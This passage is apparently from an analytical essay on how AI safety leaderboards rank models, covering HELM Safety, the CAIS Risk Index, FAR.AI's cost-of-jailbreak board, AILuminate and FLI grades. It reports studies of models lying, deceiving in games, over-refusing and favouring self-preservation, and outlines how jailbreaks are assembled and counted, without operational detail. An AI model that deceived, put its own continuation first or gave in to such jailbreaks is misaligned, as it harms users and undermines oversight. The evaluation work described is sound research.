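The extra terms change sign when i and j swap places, so the two win chances still add up to 100%. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, we can set all three strengths to zero and give the models these values:

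| Model | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.59 | 0 |
| Y | −0.80 | 1.38 |
| Z | −0.80 | −1.38 |

The extra terms then come to about 2.2 for X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X, and the formula correctly predicts a 90% win in each case. However, these predictions no longer come from a single list, and sorting the models by θ would ignore the extra terms and hide the cycle again. Estimating these terms also requires more data, especially for models that have rarely been compared with each other.

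Nash averaging produces one rating per model, but it changes how much each opponent counts. It uses a game in which two players each secretly choose a model and the models then compete. A player who always chose X would lose to one who chose Z, so the best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy. A model's rating is its average result against an opponent drawn with these probabilities.

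In the cycle, each model has a probability of one third and all three get the same rating. If we add a copy of Y, the two copies split Y's third and no rating changes, so a developer gains nothing by submitting duplicates. In the Bradley–Terry fit, the same copy put X 144 Elo points above Z. When a game has several equilibria, the method chooses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that only one such equilibrium exists.

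Every model with a positive probability gets the same rating, so Nash averaging often leaves several models tied for first place. In the 2018 paper, for example, human players tied with the best AI agents. The probabilities can also change abruptly. In a game between GPT-5, Gemini 3 and gpt-oss-120B, which form a cycle in aiXamine, each would have a probability of one third. But half a point more on code security would break the cycle and give GPT-5 all the probability.

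Nash averaging works only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) extends the idea to other games and more players. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a general method for such games, and its ratings are also unaffected by copies.

### What preference votes reveal about safety

None of these methods can add information that the verdicts lack. A vote on Arena records which of two answers a user liked better. It can reflect a failure that the user notices, such as an insult or a needless refusal, but not a security flaw in code that the user never checks. Sometimes it rewards the less safe model, because a user who asks for help with a crime may vote for the model that helps.

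*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This is too broad, since users can check some answers, for example by running code. But the concern is fair when users judge safety, because they often can't tell that anything went wrong.

Rare harms barely affect a rating, even if users notice them. Suppose a model causes a severe harm in 1% of its answers, loses every one of those votes, and wins half of its other contests. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by about 3.5 Elo points, less than the standard error after 3,000 votes.

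Ratings are also purely relative, so if every model became more harmful to the same degree, no rating would have to change. Arena lets users mark both answers as bad, but Moondra and colleagues left those votes out of their analysis, and a Bradley–Terry fit could only count them as ties.

Contests can measure safety more directly if they are judged on safety. In RedTeam Arena, players try to make models produce forbidden phrases, and the project rates the players, phrases and models together. The ratings again depend on the assumption of a single strength, which implies that a player who is better at breaking one model is better at breaking all of them. The aiXamine results don't fit this assumption, because Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 were each better at resisting a different kind of attack.

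Arena now measures safety without relying on votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion when people use AI agents for real tasks.

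## How published safety leaderboards reach their order

Several organisations publish leaderboards that are specifically about safety. They use different rules, and they don't all rate the same kind of thing:

| Board | What it rates | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Models | Average score on five tests |
| CAIS Risk Index | Models | Average score on six tests |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Models with their developers' safeguards | Cost of finding a reliable jailbreak |
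| AILuminate | Chat systems | Number of unsafe answers compared with a reference system |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Average of experts' grades |

### Averages of test scores

HELM Safety gives equal weight to five tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team consist of harmful requests. XSTest, the only test that penalises over-refusal, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. Two language models mark the answers on every test except BBQ, where the tested model has to give exactly the right option.

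The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the scores of eight leading models as of 31 May 2026:

| Model | HarmBench | Simple SafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
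| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Gemini's average is 0.87 only if we leave out its zero on BBQ. Including the zero lowers the average to 0.70 and moves Gemini down to seventh. Gemini may have scored zero because it gave its answers in a format the marking program didn't accept. That is more likely than extreme bias, because BBQ questions have three options, so a model that guessed would score about 0.33, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 on the version that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported.

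Leaving out the zero is therefore reasonable, but Mistral's 0.14 is also below chance and still counts. If we leave BBQ out for every model, DeepSeek rises from seventh to fifth and GLM falls from sixth to last.

The table gives no margins of error. When we recalculate the averages from the five test scores, Qwen leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.004. That difference has a standard error of at least 0.003 from the limited number of prompts alone. The tests also no longer separate the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* mark all four tests as saturated.

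HELM Safety mostly measures how models respond to plain requests. The original HarmBench applies 16 kinds of attack to its requests, but HELM uses them without these attacks. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one kind of automated attack for nine older models, scores fell by an average of 26% and seven of the 36 pairs of models switched order. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth. The leaderboard also leaves out privacy, factual accuracy and how models behave as agents.

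#### The CAIS Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also uses a plain average, but of very different tests. Its Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. It covers:

- **Agent attacks:** how vulnerable AI agents are to malicious requests and prompt injection.
- **Virology:** how many hazardous expert-level questions the model answers instead of refusing.
- **Overconfidence:** how far the model's stated confidence on difficult academic questions is from its accuracy.
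- **Lying:** how often the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.
- **Deception in games:** how often it deceives others in text-based games.
- **Harm in games:** how often it takes needlessly harmful actions in text adventures.

CAIS chose tests on which models don't automatically improve as they become more capable. These are the results from 15 May 2026, again from the Future of Life Institute:

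| Model | Agent attacks | Virology | Over-confidence | Lying | Deception in games | Harm in games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
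| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 each do better on three of the six tests. Claude's 7.5-point lead comes almost entirely from virology, and without that test the two averages would be 33.3 and 33.9. The lead is a good reason to prefer Claude for someone who worries mainly about biological weapons, but not for someone worried about lying or hijacked agents.

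Qwen has no score for agent attacks, so its average covers only five tests. This helps Qwen, because most models do badly on the missing test. If its agent-attack score fell within the range of the other seven models' scores, Qwen could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh.

The index has no test of over-refusal, bias or privacy, and the published averages have no margins of error.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

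FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead asks how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources.
2. Combine them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and have experts put together another 500.
3. Try each one on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.
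4. Call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.
5. Estimate how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

These were the results in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
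| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

This rule suits cases where attackers can keep trying, because it measures how long they would have to search. Under it, strong defences in one domain also can't offset weak defences in another, since one universal jailbreak in any domain is enough.

FAR.AI's board accounts for uncertainty better than the two averages do. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the counts and, where the team found no universal jailbreak, only a lower bound on the cost. That bound depends partly on how many jailbreaks the team tried. Finding none in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. So the board doesn't establish which of the top two models is harder to break, but the gap between them and the other two is far too large to be noise. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change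 the dollar figures but not the ranking.

A single cost can hide differences between domains. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in the other four domains. Random search found more overall in Grok 4.5. Whether the update made Grok safer therefore depends on how much someone cares about biology compared with the other domains.

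The test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because the team postponed them to a later version. It also covers only deliberate misuse in these five domains, and the cost figure does not penalize over-refusal.

### Grades against a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives chat systems grades instead of places. Its AILuminate safety benchmark uses 12,000 private prompts per language across 12 categories of hazard. A group of specially trained models decides which answers break the rules. The grade depends on how the share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system:

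| Grade | Unsafe answers | If the reference system gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Under 0.1% |

"Excellent" has a fixed threshold, but the other grades depend on how a system compares with this reference system. If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that gave unsafe answers only 1% of the time, a system that gave them 0.8% of the time would fall from "Very Good" to "Good" even though its answers hadn't changed.

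The grades are also deliberately coarse. Systems with 1.1% and 2.9% unsafe answers would both be graded Good, although one fails more than twice as often. This loses information, but it avoids ranking systems by differences that could be noise. MLCommons warns about noise from automatic marking, which matters most near the top of the scale. An Excellent grade requires fewer than 12 unsafe answers in 12,000, but a marker that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would flag about 120 even if every answer were safe.

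Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several frontier models received grades of Good or Very Good. No system was graded Excellent, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft version that repeats the safety test with jailbreaks added. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and that the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points.

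The jailbreak results are anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose a model. MLCommons also considers the marking too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. Both versions test a single prompt and a single answer, not long conversations, which is why the safety benchmark leaves out bias. Only unsafe answers count, so neither version penalises over-refusal.

### Expert grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, rates companies in its index. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in the domains they knew about, using fixed descriptions of what each grade means. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

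| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
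| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

Going by FLI's letter grades, one company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs, compared with two of the 190 pairs of leading models in aiXamine. This may be partly because FLI relies mainly on what companies publish, and companies that publish a lot about one area of safety tend to publish a lot about the others. Some experts may also have graded several domains, so a good impression in one could have carried over to another.

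Letter grades also hide small reversals. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but OpenAI was slightly ahead before rounding, so neither company dominates the other. Alibaba's letter grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in governance, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score. That can happen only because FLI averaged the unrounded grades.

Z.ai's lead of 0.01 is meaningless in practice. FLI keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how much the experts disagreed, so readers can't tell how large a gap has to be before it matters. The experts also change between editions. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, which a change of one panel member could easily cause. (One passage of the report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard gives it a C.)

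FLI can't verify what companies report about themselves. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this information. It also acknowledges that its current harms domain leaves out effects such as damage to education and concentration of power.

### Where the boards agree

FLI's tables let readers compare several boards on the same eight models. Besides HELM Safety and the CAIS index, the tables include AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. AIR-Bench measures how often models refuse 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM averages six dimensions, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy.

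| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | **0.62** | **34.8** |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | **0.98** | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | **0.94** | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
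| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Three different models come first, but Mistral comes last on all four boards. If we treat each board as one measure, one model dominates the other in 17 of the 28 pairs. Four unrelated measures would produce only 3.5 such pairs on average, so the boards agree much more than chance would predict. They agree least about the leaders. Claude, GPT-5.5, Qwen and GLM are all on the Pareto front. (Gemini's AIR-Bench average must contain an error, because it is lower than all four of the category scores it summarises. Any value between those category scores would still give 17 pairs.)

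#### Different tests or different rules

HELM Safety and the CAIS index put six of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. Both use plain averages, but the six disagreements may not all come from the choice of tests, because an average also depends on how widely each test's scores are spread. We can separate the two causes by keeping CAIS's tests and replacing the average with a Borda count.

CAIS's average puts Claude above GPT-5.5 and GLM above Gemini, while HELM has both pairs the other way round. A Borda count over the seven models with complete CAIS results gives HELM's order for both pairs, so these two disagreements depend on how CAIS combines its results.

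The other four all involve Qwen, which HELM ranks first and CAIS ranks below Claude, GPT-5.5, Grok and GLM. A Borda count on the five CAIS tests that Qwen took still puts it below all four models, so the disagreement comes from the boards' different tests rather than the aggregation rule. Qwen scores 0.99 on HarmBench's plain harmful requests, but it answers 99.5% of CAIS's hazardous virology questions and is badly overconfident.

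GLM's results also depend on what a board tests. It has the best score on AIR-Bench, where refusing is always right, and by far the worst on XSTest, where many requests are harmless. We would expect this from a model that refuses too much, but over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, because GLM also has the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful requests.

FAR.AI tested three of these eight models and found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in GPT-5.5. HELM and CAIS also put GPT-5.5 ahead of the other two, but this is weak evidence of agreement, since two unrelated rankings of three models have the same leader a third of the time. Grok 4.3 refused 91% of HarmBench's harmful requests when HELM asked them directly, yet FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks in it, so a high score for refusing plain requests doesn't show that a model can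 withstand an attacker.

FLI's index is not an independent check on the other boards, because its experts saw all four sets of scores when they graded current harms. It also ranks companies on more than their models' test scores. Alibaba makes Qwen, the leader on HELM Safety, but comes sixth of nine companies and has published no safety framework.

### Combining evidence from different sources

The leaderboards that rate models run each test the same way on every model, apart from a few gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* has no shared test and instead converts public evidence on ten models into seven indicators, including capability, jailbreak resistance and transparency. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest composite safety score, about 0.78, but the paper advises against reading the table as a ranking.

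Its two main reasons are that the composite mixes how models behave with how much their developers disclose, and that 13 of the 70 scores are estimates. The second problem may be larger than the paper suggests, because a separate table about the sources labels 27 of the scores as estimated, including eight of the ten for resistance to 100 jailbreak attempts.

Most surprisingly, Mistral Large 3 scores 0.48 on that indicator, second only to Llama 4 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.37. But in a HELM test that used no jailbreaks, Mistral Large 3 handled only 47% of harmful requests safely. Claude's figure matches Gray Swan's prompt-injection result for 100 tries, so the two models probably didn't face the same attacks. The paper is right to play down its ranking, because its scores can show where public evidence is missing but not which of these models is safer.

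### Relative rank and absolute safety

Even a perfect ranking would show only which models are safer than others, not whether any of them is safe enough for a particular use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model when it launched the Risk Index in 2025, with a score of 33.6. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first of the eight models in FLI's table with a slightly worse score of 34.8, but it still answered 42% of the hazardous virology questions.

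A company can also rise in a ranking without improving. Meta moved from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index between December 2025 and July 2026. Its score rose from 1.10 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the companies that had been just above it fell to 0.88 or lower.

Some boards add a fixed standard. AILuminate has its threshold for Excellent, and FLI's experts grade companies against written descriptions. FAR.AI has a Minimal Standard, which a model fails if attackers can readily find reliable jailbreaks of known types. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this standard as a floor and says that a model with no universal jailbreaks "is not certified secure". It also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. For the public, the safety of the weakest capable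 model may therefore matter more than which model comes first.

Most of these standards still concern answers to single requests or short conversations, but models increasingly act as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a new tracker found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

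The dispute about Anthropic shows how easily people can confuse the two questions. Anthropic came first in FLI's index in July 2026. In November, a statement organised by CAIS called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). Max Tegmark, the chair of FLI, signed it. CAIS also runs the Risk Index, on which Claude did best among the eight models.

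These positions are consistent. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. FLI's experts and the organisers of the statement both criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Tegmark had already said of the whole industry that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

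Anthropic supports having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if other leading developers verifiably do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced that the company had on its own delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

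Anthropic's critics can accept that it is ahead of its competitors and still think it shouldn't be building such systems. The disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable and whether a company should stop when its rivals don't, and its place on a leaderboard wouldn't resolve either question.

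## What a single ranking discards and when little is lost

In Deniz and colleagues' table of 20 models, dominance orders only two of the 190 pairs, but the published ranking orders all of them. We can measure how much of that ranking comes from dominance alone by counting the rankings that agree with the two pairs dominance orders.

Both pairs have the same loser, so a ranking respects dominance if it puts Qwen3.5-4B below both Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-9B. One third of all rankings do. Twenty models have 20! possible orders, so the number of linear extensions is

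20!/3 ≈ 8 × 10^17.

We can also express this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one order of 20 models takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. Dominance supplies log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, and the aggregation rule and its weights supply the rest. If we ignore leads of one point or less, dominance orders five pairs but still supplies only four bits.

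Weighted averages can produce only a tiny share of these rankings. As the weights change, the ranking stays the same until two models tie. For each pair, the weights that produce a tie form a flat cut through the space of possible weights. Nine weights that add up to 1 have eight dimensions, and n cuts divide an eight-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, 8)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 190 cuts, this is about 38 trillion, so weighted averages can reach fewer than one in 21,000 of the linear extensions. Dominance rules out two thirds of all rankings, while the decision to use a weighted average rules out more than 99.99%.

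These figures make the leaderboard look more arbitrary than it is, because dominance treats even absurd weights as acceptable. For example, GPT-5 doesn't dominate Grok 3, because Grok 3 answers 6.5% more of the harmless requests and leads by 0.1 points on unusual writing styles. But GPT-5 leads on the other seven measures, including by 42.8 points on jailbreak resistance. If all the other measures were weighted equally, harmless requests would need about 61% of the total weight for Grok 3 to come out ahead, and few buyers would choose such weights.

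### What else disappears

A ranking also hides the sizes of the gaps. GPT-5 ranks one place above Gemini 3 and leads it by 1.2 points, while Gemma4-31B ranks third and Claude-4.5 fourth even though both score 80.0.

A single ranking also doesn't show where a model is weak. Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 rank next to each other, but about 26% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Gemma and only 1.5% against Claude, while Gemma led by 16 points on fairness.

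Information about the severity of failures can disappear before anyone ranks the models. Suppose a tester scores each model by the percentage of its answers that do no harm. Model F, which causes a small harm in 10% of its answers, scores 90, and model S, which causes a severe harm in 1%, scores 99. These scores don't show that each of S's failures is much worse, and no way of weighting them can recover that information.

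### When one number is enough

A single ranking discards little if all the measures reflect one underlying ability. Suppose a model's ability is θ and its expected score on measure i is fᵢ(θ), where every fᵢ rises with θ. Of any two models, the one with higher ability then has the higher expected score on every measure, so dominance orders every pair and any positive weights give the same ranking.

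Real scores also vary for reasons specific to each test. Suppose ability accounts for 75% of the variance on each of ten measures, the remaining variance is independent across measures, and scores are normally distributed. One model then beats the other on all ten measures in only about 40% of pairs, and the other 60% are incomparable. But the average of the ten measures correlates 0.98 with ability, so it ranks the models by ability almost perfectly. A large number of incomparable pairs therefore doesn't prove that a single ranking loses much.

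Capability benchmarks are fairly close to the case where a single ranking loses little. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

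*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two other studies, one that found three factors and one in which a two-factor statistical model fitted acceptably. The average correlation between tests was still 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second.

A single ability level is also useful for prediction. Lin and Lin left some benchmarks out, estimated one ability per model from the rest, and compared the order of those estimates with the models' ranking on each omitted benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for models with good coverage and 0.80 for a broader group. Plain averages of standardised scores did almost as well, at 0.83 and 0.77.

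Gordienko and colleagues connect this evidence with single-peaked rankings. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 MMLU subjects. Being single-peaked is weaker than reflecting one ability, because different metrics can still rank different models first.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put general capability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, and most models need not have taken all of them. As Lin and Lin describe the underlying method, it estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a discrimination a for each benchmark. Discrimination is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI uses logistic curves to relate the index to scores, so the expected score has the form

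1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the second competitor, plus the factor a. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. For example, suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. The new benchmark is then harder by ln(9), or about 2.2 units. If a second model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 75%, it is about 1.1 units more capable than the first, and we would expect it to score 96% on the old benchmark.

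Epoch AI's index remains useful after individual benchmarks stop separating the best models. But two models with the same index value aren't necessarily good at the same things. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

Whether one number is enough depends partly on who takes the tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score nearly perfectly on some abstract reasoning tests and close to chance on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. One index can't produce both patterns, so the post uses four skills. A single factor that describes today's models well might also fail for models built or trained very differently.

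### Whether safety is one ability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared common safety benchmarks with capability scores and training compute across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities. A single ranking based on those benchmarks would lose little information, but it would mostly repeat the capability ranking. A developer could then present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title means. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, since the test could be noisy.

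*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its correlation with capability depended on how the team scored the same answers. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the general-knowledge test MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16.

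Wang and colleagues could compare 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. With balanced accuracy as the R-Judge score, one model dominates the other in 38 of the 153 pairs, about the quarter we would expect if the three measures were unrelated.

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the second-worst score on InjecAgent, where it resisted only 32% of attacks. It may do well on AgentHarm partly because it is a weak agent, since an agent that tries to complete a harmful task and fails also gets a good score.

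More capable models tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Tests of similar behaviour agreed more closely. For example, after adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, although the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

These are small samples of models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety seemed to conflict among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a strong trade-off among a few models may be due to chance.

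#### Three factors instead of one

The largest study gives more direct evidence against a single safety ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Only the three-factor solution met the usual standard for a good fit.

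The factors were:

- **Refusal strictness:** how readily a model refuses, whether the request is harmful or only looks harmful.
- **Truthfulness:** mainly TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
- **Contextual harm:** mainly AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which covers health.

Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01), while contextual harm and refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65. The studies used different models and methods, so the 47% isn't strictly comparable with the 75% for capability, but the difference is large. Do-Not-Answer oddly belongs with truthfulness, which suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

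The first factor is a particular problem for averages because it raises some safety scores and lowers others. If two measures have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average captures a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation in each:

| Measures averaged | Correlation | Variation captured in each |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both harmful requests | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Two unrelated measures | 0 | 50% |
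| Either of these and OR-Bench-Hard, harmless requests that look harmful | −0.67 to −0.77 | 11.5% to 16.5% |

A single score summarises models' results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench very well. But averaging HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard hides most of the differences between models, because a model that refuses nearly everything can get the same average as one that refuses almost nothing. The correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are much stronger than the −0.39 between jailbreak resistance and performance on harmless requests in aiXamine, probably because OR-Bench-Hard contains especially difficult cases.

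#### Evidence for a general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many with several rounds of pressure, covering 37 behaviours such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The main exception was self-preservation: models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on general alignment.

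This is good evidence that a single number can be informative, but it has two weaknesses. With only 24 models and 37 behaviours, a factor analysis can easily be unstable. A single model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all the answers, so a general bias towards some models' style could make their scores agree across behaviours. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.84, which limits how large this bias could be, but it often disagreed with people about which specific failures had occurred.

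Both studies may be right. Petrova and Burden's judge gave top marks to answers that were both appropriate and helpful, so a needless refusal could lower the score in any scenario. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used benchmarks that each reward either refusing or answering. A single number is easier to defend when every test balances caution against helpfulness than when it combines tests that reward opposite behaviour.

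### Costs for buyers and incentives for developers

How much a buyer loses by following a leaderboard depends on what they value. The table shows what happens if four buyers all choose GPT-5, aiXamine's overall leader. Each gives equal weight to the measures listed and ignores the rest.

| Measures the buyer values | Best model for that buyer | Its score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | GPT-5 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
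| Harmless requests, hallucination | Gemini 3 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| Fairness, adversarial robustness | Gemma4-31B | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Jailbreak resistance, privacy | Claude-4.5 | 88.6 | 79.8 |

The second buyer loses less than three points, which may be too little to justify further research. The last buyer loses almost nine. These buyers have extreme priorities, so for most people the loss would be smaller.

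A total can do more damage as a target for training. Suppose the developer of model A from the opening example wants a higher place on a leaderboard that averages the three measures equally. One round of training to reduce refusals adds three points for harmless requests but costs two points of jailbreak resistance. After six rounds, the scores are:

| Model A | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Harmless requests | Average |
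|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80.0 |
| After | 78 | 70 | 98 | 82.0 |

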